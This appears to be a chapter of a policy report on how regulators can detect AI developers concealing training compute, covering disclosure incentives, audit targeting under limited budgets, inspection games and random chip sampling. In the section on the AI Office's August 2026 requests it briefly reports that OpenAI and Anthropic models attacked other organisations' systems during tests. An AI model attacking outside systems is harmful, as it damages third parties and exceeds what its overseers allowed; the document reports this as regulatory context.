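An analyst who estimates a developer's chips from sales data can use that estimate to calculate how much electricity the chips need and what they cost. The three figures amount to one signal, because if the sales figure is 30% too high, the other two will be too, and all three will still agree. Real power readings or invoices that match the estimate are stronger evidence, because they could have shown it was wrong.

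Suppose 5% of developers have undisclosed compute, and a signal appears for 60% of them and 10% of the others. When the signal appears, the chance that a developer has undisclosed compute rises from 5% to 24%. A second signal with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would raise it to 65%. If the second signal is just the first one converted into megawatts, the chance stays at 24%.

Separate measurements aren't enough to indicate unreported training if they share an innocent explanation. When a chatbot becomes popular, its developer rents more chips, uses more electricity and pays larger bills. An auditor could confirm all three from different sources and learn only that the chatbot has more users. The evidence would be much stronger if an engineer reported an undeclared run on a particular cluster over 15 days in March, and the cloud provider's records showed 20,000 chips working together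 there on those dates. Growing demand might explain why the chips were busy, but not why the engineer's dates matched the records.

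## What a developer's silence tells an auditor

Most AI developers don't publish their training compute, so an auditor often has no figure to compare with a benchmark score, a power reading or an engineer's tip. Economists have a precise argument for treating such silence as suspicious, but its premises mostly fail for training compute. Roughly, the argument is that a developer could clear itself by publishing a low number, so if it publishes nothing, the number may not be low.

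### The unraveling argument

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the same argument about sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of their goods. In it, a seller can stay silent but can't lie, because customers can check whatever it shows them. The seller with the best goods proves their quality so that customers don't assume they're average. Customers then expect less of the sellers who are still silent, so the next-best seller has a reason to prove its quality too. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the seller with the worst goods is silent, and customers can infer from its silence that its goods are the worst.

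A low training compute figure is good news for a developer. Suppose the EU threshold is 10 × 10^24 FLOP, as it is now, and three developers used 2, 6 and 20 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor knows the three totals but not which developer each belongs to.

1. While all three are silent, the auditor expects each to have used the average, 9.3 × 10^24, and gives each a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold.
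2. The developer at 2 × 10^24 opens its records. The other two now average 13 × 10^24, and each has a one-in-two chance of being above.
3. The developer at 6 × 10^24 now looks more than twice as large as it is, so it opens its records too.
4. The last developer must have used 20 × 10^24, and the auditor knows this without seeing a single document from it.

Even here, the first step depends on how the auditor decides whom to audit. The initial average is below the threshold, so an auditor who relied on averages would audit none of the three developers, and none would need to prove anything. The developer at 2 × 10^24 has a reason to disclose its compute only if a one-in-three suspicion already harms it.

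### How many developers publish their compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of public information, mostly about each company's flagship model in May 2025. Nine items concern compute. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run.

| Developer | Compute items disclosed, out of nine | Training compute | Size of training data | Weights |
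|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 each | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 | No | No | No |

Calling all 11 companies silent is slightly harsh. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish their models' weights and the size of their training data, which is usually enough for an outsider to estimate the compute. The other eight disclose neither their training compute nor the information needed to calculate it.

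Some of this fits the unraveling argument. IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run at $2 million. At $2 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation, that buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the EU threshold. At the same rates, Writer's $6 million of compute would buy about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The two companies that disclosed their spending seem to be well below the threshold. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most compute.

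But by the same argument, other developers with low compute should disclose it, and many don't. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, 6% of the EU threshold, and gave no figure in 2025. Its newer model would have needed about 17 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Such an increase is possible, but the company stopped reporting its energy use and carbon emissions at the same time, so it may have stopped publishing this kind of information altogether.

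Silence is also becoming more common. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The average score fell by 17 points, but the two years' scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers made several items stricter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, data set sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

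### What proof would cost

Unraveling happens only if proof is cheap. Suppose an audit costs a developer €1 million in staff time and legal fees, and proof costs €400,000. The auditor can afford one audit and picks a silent developer at random. If all three developers in the example stay silent, each expects to lose about €333,000, so proof isn't worth buying.

If the developers at 2 and 6 × 10^24 each expect the other to prove its total, though, staying silent would carry a one-in-two chance of an audit and an expected loss of €500,000, so proof would be cheaper. The same costs can lead to general silence or full disclosure, depending on what developers expect of each other. If proof cost €200,000, general silence would not last even if no developer expected another to prove its total.

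Publishing information seems to take few resources. The training-content summaries that the AI Act requires follow a template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five of these summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* and gave four a passing grade. The best came from Swiss AI, for its open model Apertus. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a summary, well-funded companies can too.

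That is a fair reply to a large company that complains about paperwork, but a summary isn't proof. A published FLOP count isn't proof either, because outsiders can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. To prove a low total, a developer would have to open its training logs and account for its chips, which is most of what a compute audit involves. A developer that didn't keep the logs of an old run can't prove its total. And because it is easy to publish a false figure, a developer with something to hide may do that instead of staying silent.

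### Other reasons for silence

The sellers in the 1981 papers all want customers to think well of their goods, but many AI developers have little reason to care whether the public thinks their compute is low. One that has already notified the Commission of a model above the threshold has no reason to show that its compute is low. A start-up that is raising money might even prefer investors to think its training run was larger than it was. The AI Act also requires little of this information to be public, as Wan and colleagues point out, so a developer may have told only the Commission. An auditor at the AI Office should check the Office's own files before drawing conclusions from a missing web page.

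A company's silence also depends on its rivals, because it loses nothing by withholding its compute figures when none of its main competitors publishes theirs. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a good one.

Protecting trade secrets is a more respectable motive for silence. Companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and a FLOP count can also reveal roughly how much data a model processed in training. If the developer has published the model's weights, a rival can estimate this by dividing the compute by six times the number of active parameters. A developer with a low total may have the same motive, since it might well want to hide that it matched a competitor with a fifth of the compute.

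The auditor also has to know that there is something to disclose. A company that trains a model only for internal use, or doesn't offer it in Europe, may have no duty to the Commission and no reason to explain itself. Among the companies that declined to take part in the index, one didn't regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this sort of transparency inappropriate for companies that serve businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second reason is weak, because the three highest-scoring companies all serve mainly businesses. The third is plausible for a small team, but a large one could also use it as an excuse.

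With foreign developers, an auditor may mistake a failed search for silence. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they still warn that they may have missed information. They also ran an AI agent alongside the human researchers for the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. For an average of 13 items per company, the agent found information that the humans had missed, and for eight it missed information that they had found. Most of this new information was about how companies release and monitor their models. In the part of the index that includes compute, the agent added information on at most one item per company, so poor searching probably doesn't explain the missing FLOP counts.

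### How much suspicion silence deserves

This example keeps the earlier assumption that 5% of developers have undisclosed compute and adds that all of them publish nothing. If 11 of 13 honest developers also publish nothing, as in the index, silence raises the chance that a developer has undisclosed compute from 5% to 5.9%. If the auditor counts as silent only developers that also withhold the inputs, and eight of the 13 honest ones withhold them, the chance rises to 7.9%. Neither increase is much of a reason to audit one developer over another.

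If only one honest developer in ten stayed silent, the same calculation would give 34%. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from silence where disclosure is normal but almost nothing where it's rare. Even the 34% assumes that developers with undisclosed compute stay silent instead of publishing a false total.

### The AI Office's requests in August 2026

The AI Office has already used silence to choose which companies to question, though about training data rather than compute. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, one group of its first formal information requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal compliance talks. The Office asked them for detailed summaries and an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright rules. The other group of requests covered safety and security, including independent evaluation of models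 and monitoring after release.

The number in the second group may be lower than that. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier gave "more than 30" as the total number of companies for both topics. The Commission didn't publish their names, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models attacked other organisations' systems during tests. She said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

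None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which would normally involve a FLOP count, but he doesn't report that the AI Office asked for the count.

Mondaq gives 29 August as the date the Commission sent the requests, while Mätzler gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, and 24 August was a Monday while 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend, which is reported in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, but none of the accounts quotes it on when it sent them.

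The companies probably had to reply, although Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But requests to model providers come under Article 91 of the AI Act, which obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Rhein-Zeitung also describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding. Regnier did call the letters "simple requests for information", but he may only have meant that the Commission wasn't accusing anyone.

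By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article notes that a request doesn't establish a breach.

If Mondaq describes the selection correctly, it was sensible. A company with trade secrets to protect, or too few staff to fill in the template, could have said so in the informal talks, so those that had neither published nor talked had fewer innocent explanations left. Some were still possible, because under Article 111 developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and a small foreign developer may not realise that the Act applies to it.

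The requests are a weaker precedent for compute. Providers must publish a training-data summary, so once any transition period is over, a missing summary is itself a breach and the AI Office doesn't need to infer anything from it. The Act doesn't require providers to publish their training compute, so a developer that keeps the figure private has broken no rule.

### Harsh scores or best estimates

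An auditor who ranks developers by compute must enter a figure for those that publish nothing. In an earlier example, an outsider estimated that a model had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 and roughly a one-in-five chance of exceeding the EU threshold. The auditor could enter the best estimate or penalise the developer's silence by entering the top of the range.

A researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck, describes the same dilemma for people who assess AI companies' risks from outside. If assessors use their best guess, any company doing worse than they expect is better off keeping quiet. In the example, a developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would stay at 6 × 10^24 on the auditor's list as long as it said nothing. Under the harsh rule, it would gain nothing from silence, and a developer that had used only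 3 × 10^24 would have a strong reason to open its records.

The harsh rule makes the list less accurate, though. About four in five of the developers it places above the threshold would really be below it. Buck warns that companies can easily discredit such scores, especially among their own employees, who know the facts. AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. A regulator should worry about this more than a website does, because the regulator depends on those employees for tips. An engineer who knows that the regulator's figure is five times too high may not trust it with a report. Buck still thinks assuming the worst may be workable and worth trying.

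A regulator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by separating its estimate of a developer's compute from its decision about whom to question first. It can record 6 × 10^24 as its estimate, note that the developer has supplied no documents, and move that developer up the list of companies to question, without claiming that the developer used 1.6 × 10^25.

An auditor could also treat an explained gap more leniently than an unexplained one. The transparency index gives a company credit if it says that it lacks a piece of information and names who holds it, and usually if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. An answer such as "our cloud provider has the records" is useful because it shows the auditor where to look next.

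### Asking before auditing

Some developers are silent only because nobody has asked them. When the index's researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, rather than relying on public information, several disclosed their FLOP counts and hardware for the first time. Companies that were shown their provisional scores in 2025 then clarified or corrected information on an average of about 19 items, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. These requests were voluntary, and participation later fell, which suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on goodwill.

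A formal request has legal force and is much less intrusive than an evaluation of the model, in which the European Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing. A request takes only a letter, which the Commission can send before opening proceedings. For compute, the letter could ask for the number of active parameters, tokens processed and chip hours, and for the working papers behind the total. The developer replies in confidence, which removes much of the objection that a reply would expose trade secrets.

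Refusing to answer such a letter is also much more suspicious than not publishing a number. Suppose 10% of honest developers fail to answer a compulsory request, perhaps because they are disorganised, and 50% of developers with undisclosed compute fail to answer. If a developer didn't answer, the chance that it has undisclosed compute would then rise from 5% to 21%.

The main weakness of a request is that the developer writes the answer. A developer that has already understated its compute can do so again, though it then risks a fine for the misleading reply as well. Requests also take time. Seven weeks after the August letters, the Commission was still reviewing the answers. A request also alerts the developer, which matters if an insider has reported a hidden training run and the evidence could disappear. In that case, the auditor would do better to get the cloud provider's records first,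 if it can. If a developer's silence is its only unusual feature, alerting it does little harm, and the evidence justifies little more than a letter.

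## Choosing audit targets on a limited budget

Sending a letter takes the authority almost no staff time, but a compute audit occupies specialists who could be auditing another developer. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity, and concluded that a public body may need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US. They assume that some audits need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. These are rough estimates for audits of models and security, and there is too little experience of compute audits to give a better figure. If a compute audit also took a dozen people, a team of 60 could run five at a time.

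### The pool of possible targets

The number of models above the legal thresholds is growing quickly. The table gives the median forecasts from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* for the total number of released models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
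| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast assumes that the compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year, that developers spend 30–40% of it training models they release, and that they divide this training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. When the forecasters applied their method to 2020–2023, the real counts all fell within the 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this result provides weaker support than a test on new data would. The 2026 figures are also hard to check because most recent closed models have no public compute estimate.

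These numbers are also of limited use to an auditor because they cover models above the threshold. A developer that has declared a model above 10^25 FLOP already has the upper-tier duties in Europe, so it gains little there by understating the total. The developers hiding compute are among those that declare less than 10^25 FLOP or nothing, and no forecast counts them. The Commission sent its August letters to more than 30 companies, which suggests a pool of dozens of developers rather than thousands.

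An authority could narrow the pool by looking first at models close to the frontier. In the same forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest training run up to that point, and that number stays roughly constant through 2028. But the authority would need to know the size of the largest run, and frontier developers publish the least about their compute.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead define the frontier by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This would include a distilled model that took little compute to train. They accept that triggers based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Revenue is easy to check, but a start-up may train a large model before it has sold anything. Spending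 is an earlier but ambiguous sign.

### Forty developers and five audits

Suppose an authority supervises 40 developers, each of which has declared either less than 10^25 FLOP or nothing. Two of them have undisclosed compute, but the authority doesn't know how many do. It can afford five audits a year, and we assume for now that audits are always correct.

If it picks five developers at random, the chance of missing both is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or 76%. It therefore has a 24% chance of finding at least one.

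*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contains a similar calculation for audits inside an AI company, which would test whether staff understand the research that AI does for them. If 5% of projects would fail, 14 random audits give a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, and 45 give a 90% chance. If 25% would fail, nine audits are enough for a 90% chance. These figures assume an almost unlimited supply of projects. In a pool of 40 developers, at the 5% rate, the authority would need 12 audits for a 50% chance and 27 for a 90% chance, which is far beyond its budget. Bodkin and colleagues say auditors have to rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

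Suppose the authority has a signal with 80% sensitivity that also flags 10% of honest developers. On average, it flags 1.6 of the two developers with undisclosed compute and 3.8 of the 38 others. Of these 5.4 developers, 30% are true cases. The number flagged will vary by chance, so in some years it will exceed the number of audits available. If the authority audits up to five flagged developers and fills any spare places at random, it has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the two with undisclosed compute.

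The improvement from 24% to 91% depends entirely on the assumed accuracy, and nobody has measured the accuracy of any signal of undisclosed compute. The closest thing to a test is Epoch AI's use of benchmark scores, which put two of five honestly declared models above the threshold. A signal with 50% sensitivity and 20% false positives would flag 8.6 developers on average, and 12% of them would be true cases.

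The base rate (the share of developers that have undisclosed compute) matters as much as the signal's accuracy, and nobody knows it either. The table uses the original signal and varies only the number of developers with undisclosed compute.

| Developers with undisclosed compute, out of 40 | Average number flagged | Share of flagged that are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 17% |
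| 2 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 47% |
| 8 | 9.6 | 67% |

Even if every developer is honest, the signal flags four of them, so an authority that sees four or five flags can't tell from the number alone whether there are two offenders or none.

### Ranking by probability, harm and cost

Some missing compute matters more than other missing compute, and some audits are much cheaper than others. A simple way to take account of both is:

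Priority = probability × harm ÷ cost of the audit

Harm here means the damage that could follow if the developer avoided its duties. The authority has to score it by judgement. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Probability | Harm score | Audit cost | Probability × harm | Priority per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, no signal | 5% | 100 | €2 million | 5.0 | 2.5 |
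| Mid-sized company, one signal | 30% | 20 | €1 million | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Start-up, one signal and a tip | 65% | 5 | €0.5 million | 3.25 | 6.5 |

The start-up comes first if the authority looks only at probability, and last if it multiplies probability by harm. If it then divides by cost, the start-up comes first again. With €2 million, the authority could audit the start-up and the mid-sized company, which together score 9.25, or the large company alone, which scores 5.

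The ranking is sensitive to the harm scores, though. If the large company's score were 300 instead of 100, its priority would rise to 7.5 and it would come first. No evidence can determine a harm score to within a factor of three, so the authority should try several scores and see which developers stay near the top.

Brundage and colleagues report that the organisations that assess AI models today choose what to assess partly by expected risk and partly by what they will learn, for example by trying out a new kind of access. A regulator with almost no experience of compute audits could reasonably choose its first few audits the same way, even if that means auditing a developer slightly lower on the list.

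### Fixed triggers, tips and a random share

A fixed trigger removes most of this judgement. The authority could audit every developer that declares compute between half the threshold and the full threshold. The rule is easy to defend in court because it treats everyone alike. But eight developers might fall in that range when the authority can afford only five audits. Developers could also avoid an audit by declaring a smaller number, so one that hid 80% of its compute would be less likely to be audited than an honest one just under the threshold.

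Tips can be much more specific than any score, but the authority can't decide when they arrive. If it commits all five audits in January, it will have none left to follow up a tip from an engineer in June. And if it acts only on tips, a developer with a small, loyal team is unlikely to be audited.

If the authority audited five developers a year on a rota, it would take eight years to get through 40, by which time the models would be long out of date. Each developer would also know that it was safe from another audit for years after its turn. With a random draw from the whole pool each year, a developer audited one year could be drawn again the next.

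A mixture of targeted and random audits seems best. Suppose the authority spends four audits on flagged developers and one on a developer drawn at random from the rest. Its chance of finding at least one of the two offenders falls from about 91% to about 86%, but it gains some chance of catching a developer that shows no risk signals, and over time it learns whether its signals miss offenders. It could keep one of the four targeted audits until late in the year, in case tips come in. Bodkin and colleagues also favour a mixture and add a useful rule. Auditors may drop a case they chose on suspicion if the early evidence looks fine, but they must carry out every audit chosen at random, because dropping any would make the sample no longer random.

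### How often to audit to make honesty pay

Audits can deter developers from offending as well as catch those who do, but only if they happen often enough. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment.

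Suppose a developer that gets caught loses its gain and pays a fine. Reporting honestly then pays at least as well as cheating when:

Audit rate × detection probability ≥ gain / (gain + fine)

The detection probability is the chance that an audit finds hidden compute when there is some to find. If hiding compute is worth €50 million to a developer and the fine is €300 million, the right-hand side is 50/350, or 14.3%. If an audit finds hidden compute half the time, the authority has to audit about 29% of developers a year. In a pool of 40, that is 12 audits.

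With five random audits, each developer would have only a 12.5% chance of being audited, and a cheating developer would have a 6.25% chance of being caught. Its expected loss would be about €22 million, less than half of what it gains. If the authority could use old records to find hidden runs for three years after they took place, the chance of catching the developer would rise to 17.6%, which is enough to deter cheating in this example. But a developer that stays hidden for three years will probably have gained more than €50 million.

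A fine of €300 million is 3% of a €10 billion turnover. For a developer whose fine can't exceed €15 million, the right-hand side would be 50/65, or 77%. If an audit had a 50% chance of detecting cheating, even auditing this developer every year would not deter it. Such a developer might gain much less than €50 million by cheating, but one with rich investors and few sales might gain that much.

Assuming that detection cancels the gain is also optimistic, because a developer caught after training still has the model. If the developer keeps the whole gain and only pays the fine, the condition becomes gain / fine, and the required audit rate rises from 29% to 33%.

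Signals help a lot here because deterrence depends on a developer's chance of being audited if it cheats, not on the average audit rate. With the 80% signal and five audits, each of the two offenders has about a 69% chance of being audited and so a 35% chance of being caught. That is more than twice the chance needed for deterrence, whereas the same five audits deterred no one when the authority assigned them at random. Targeting by signal works only if developers believe the signal would flag them and if they can't easily change it.

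The calculation also assumes that developers know the rates and care only about money. A manager who fears for their career may need less deterring. A fine can't directly deter a counting mistake that nobody has noticed, but it gives the developer a reason to check its count.

### Why the inspector has to be unpredictable

The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but an authority can change it. If all developers are honest, audits find nothing and the authority has a reason to stop. Once it stops, developers can gain by cheating, so some do. Audits then become worthwhile again, and the developers go back to being honest. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and they expect both sides to randomise because no fixed choice by either side lasts.

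At the equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The authority audits at the 29% rate given earlier, which leaves developers indifferent between cheating and honesty. Developers cheat just often enough that the authority is indifferent between auditing and not. Suppose an audit costs €1 million, has a 50% chance of finding hidden compute if there is any, and is worth €40 million to the public when it does. The authority then breaks even when 5% of developers cheat, since 5% × 50% × €40 million = €1 million.

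If the legislature raises the fine from €300 million to €650 million, developers become indifferent between cheating and complying at an audit rate of about 14%, so the authority can halve its audits. The share of developers that cheat stays at 5%, because it depends only on the authority's costs and benefits. If fewer cheated, audits would no longer be worth their cost, and the authority would cut them until the share rose back to 5%. Cheaper audits do reduce cheating in this model, and at €0.5 million each, the share falls to 2.5%.

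Agarwal and colleagues derive the same pattern for a game between an AI model that answers questions and another that decides whether to check the answers. They warn that stronger penalties can weaken the incentive to audit, and that the players won't necessarily settle at the equilibrium, so a real regulator might swing between strict and lax periods.

The result is less discouraging than it looks, because it assumes that the authority decides on each audit purely by what it expects to find and doesn't count the fine as a benefit. If the authority kept the fines, or treated large ones as a success, higher fines would make audits worthwhile to it at a lower rate of cheating.

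### Promising an audit rate in advance

An authority can escape this game by announcing its audit rate and sticking to it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses that case mathematically. One of its examples is a US benefit programme that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The limit resembles a compute threshold in that it gives some claimants a reason to under-report.

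In Das and colleagues' model, the authority first sets an audit probability for each kind of report, and each person then decides what to report. If several outcomes are possible, the model assumes the one that is worst for the authority. Das and colleagues prove several results relevant to compute audits.

The authority should audit slightly more often than the deterrence condition requires. In one of the paper's examples, the critical audit rate is 25%. Everyone who can gain by lying does so below that rate, and everyone is truthful above it. At exactly 25%, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie. The authority's payoff is 0.25 at that rate but almost 1.9 just above it. In the €50 million example, the authority might therefore announce an audit rate of 30% instead of 28.6%.

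If the audit budget is below a critical size, no audit rule can eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone makes the most profitable report. For the 40 developers, with an audit that detects half of all cheating, the critical size is about 11.4 audits a year, well above the five random audits. With a budget that small, the authority does best by spending all of it on auditing the most profitable report, which here is a declaration below the threshold.

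Higher penalties and cheaper audits never make the authority worse off in this model. The authority's commitment to an audit rate explains the apparent contradiction with the inspection game. When the fine rises, a committed authority can save money by lowering its audit rate to the minimum that still keeps developers honest.

Das and colleagues also compare fixed audit rates with rates that the authority adjusts after seeing everyone's reports. Adjusting the rates brings no advantage, as long as penalties don't rise faster than the benefits of a false report and no single person can affect the overall pattern of reports.

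That last condition fails for AI. Das and colleagues assume a continuous mass of people, but in a pool of 40 developers each one is 2.5% of the total, and a change by one large company could alter the authority's whole plan. They also assume that audits always detect a lie. Their audit rates depend only on what people report, not on outside evidence, so the model can't show how an authority should combine a promised audit rate with signals. For small numbers of well-informed companies, the proofs are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for designing an audit plan.

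Maintaining the announced rate of random audits may be the hardest part. If the rate deters violations, auditors will find almost nothing, and the finance ministry will question whether the audits are needed. Publishing the number of random audits planned and completed each year would make cutting them more embarrassing. Under the AI Act, random checks would have to begin with document requests, and the AI Office could commit to a rate for those.

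### Lessons from tax and the 1963 test-ban talks

Tax authorities already combine scores with random selection. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, uses the results of earlier audits to score returns. It also audits some returns at random, which helps keep the scores accurate. The approach suits an agency that receives well over 100 million returns a year.

Risk scoring transfers poorly to AI developers because there are so few of them and no past audits to learn from. With five random audits a year and a 5% base rate, the authority would find one case every four years on average, so collecting even 20 confirmed cases to build a score would take about 80 years. Clean results would also be weak evidence of compliance. If a fifth of the 40 developers had undisclosed compute, the authority would still have a 31% chance of finding none of them in five random audits. For now, an authority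 has to choose its signals by reasoning about how they work, and a numerical risk score would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions.

Arms control is a closer parallel in pool size, since it also deals with a few powerful parties. Seismographs in the early 1960s couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on nuclear tests would have required on-site inspections. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than the science. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

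Setting an audit budget involves the same sort of judgement. Three random audits of the 40 developers would have a 15% chance of finding at least one of the two offenders, and seven would have a 32% chance, but the authority must still decide whether either chance is high enough. Daley adds that opponents of a test ban could present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification was hopeless. Opponents of compute thresholds could do the same, so an authority would be wise to say beforehand how large an omission it expects to catch, and how often.

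The parallel is imperfect because the two governments had to agree on inspections, whereas a regulator can impose them on companies in its jurisdiction. Several signals of undisclosed compute also depend on what a developer chooses to publish or sell, while a seismograph detects a physical event that a state can't easily avoid causing.

### Sampling chips instead of companies

Nuclear safeguards deal with a problem much like that of AI chips. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how their operators arrange them. Since 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency has been responsible for checking which purpose they serve. Shavit credits the system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, though nobody can know how many there would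 have been without it.

Inspectors can measure uranium after the fact, but a chip normally keeps no trace of its past work. Shavit proposes built-in software that would save a fingerprint of part of the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask the developer for training records that reproduce them.

Random sampling works far better for chips than for companies. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s uses some of them for a month on a hidden run of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. About 95% of those will have saved at least one fingerprint during the month, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run. Inspecting a little over 60 chips gives a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit puts the requirement at 771 chips a year. For a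 run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, it falls to 60 because many more chips would have taken part.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor AI chips worldwide. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to catch a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

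Most existing chips don't have the logging software, and some may lack the security features it needs. Inspectors also need a complete list of each developer's chips. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the chosen limit, because a fingerprint from the first half would look the same as one from a legal run. An authority could compensate by setting its limit at half the legal threshold, but a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could still finish with very few incriminating fingerprints.

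Random sampling works poorly for choosing between companies, but it works well inside one because a large training run uses thousands of chips. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips secretly used 20,000 of them for 15 days, or 0.8% of the year's chip-days. Without any new software, an auditor could pick 280 chip-days at random from the job-scheduling logs and ask what each was for. There is a 90% chance that at least one would belong to the hidden run, in which case the developer would have to invent a convincing explanation for it. The method fails if the developer has falsified the logs or left those chips out of them.

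### What it costs to pick an honest developer

With the 80% signal, about 70% of the flagged developers are honest. Each flagged developer has to find records, answer questions and perhaps delay other work. Brundage and colleagues note that start-ups unable to cope with even light audits might decide not to launch a product. They suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the harm without raising the audit threshold for everyone.

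Audits can also expose secrets. In 1963 both sides knew that inspectors could spy while verifying a treaty. Training records show how a company organises its most valuable work, and details that seem harmless separately may reveal its plans when combined. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that an inspection should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, an auditor who only needs to know whether a total exceeds 10^25 FLOP could examine the logs on the developer's premises and take away the calculation but not the training recipe.

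These costs affect how much suspicion should justify an audit. Suppose again that catching an offender is worth €40 million, and that an audit costs the authority €1 million and finds hidden compute half the time when it exists. If the audit also costs an honest developer €1 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of undisclosed compute is above about 10%. That justifies auditing a flagged developer at 30%, but auditing a random one at 5% is worthwhile only if the deterrence and learning it provides are valuable enough. If an honest developer would lose €10 million through a leak or a delayed release, the break-even chance rises to 37%, and auditing the flagged developer is no longer worthwhile either. Good confidentiality rules reduce this expected loss, so they let an authority act on weaker evidence.

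The burden of audits probably won't fall evenly. A developer that is unusually good at getting capability out of its compute will look suspicious every year, however honest it is, and an authority that relies on the same signal will keep auditing it. A clean audit should lower the developer's priority, by an amount that depends on how reliably the audit detects hidden compute. If an audit finds hidden compute half the time when it exists, a clean result reduces a 30% suspicion only to 18%, still above the 10% break-even point. If it finds hidden compute 90% of the time, the suspicion falls to 4%, and the authority can leave the developer alone until something changes.

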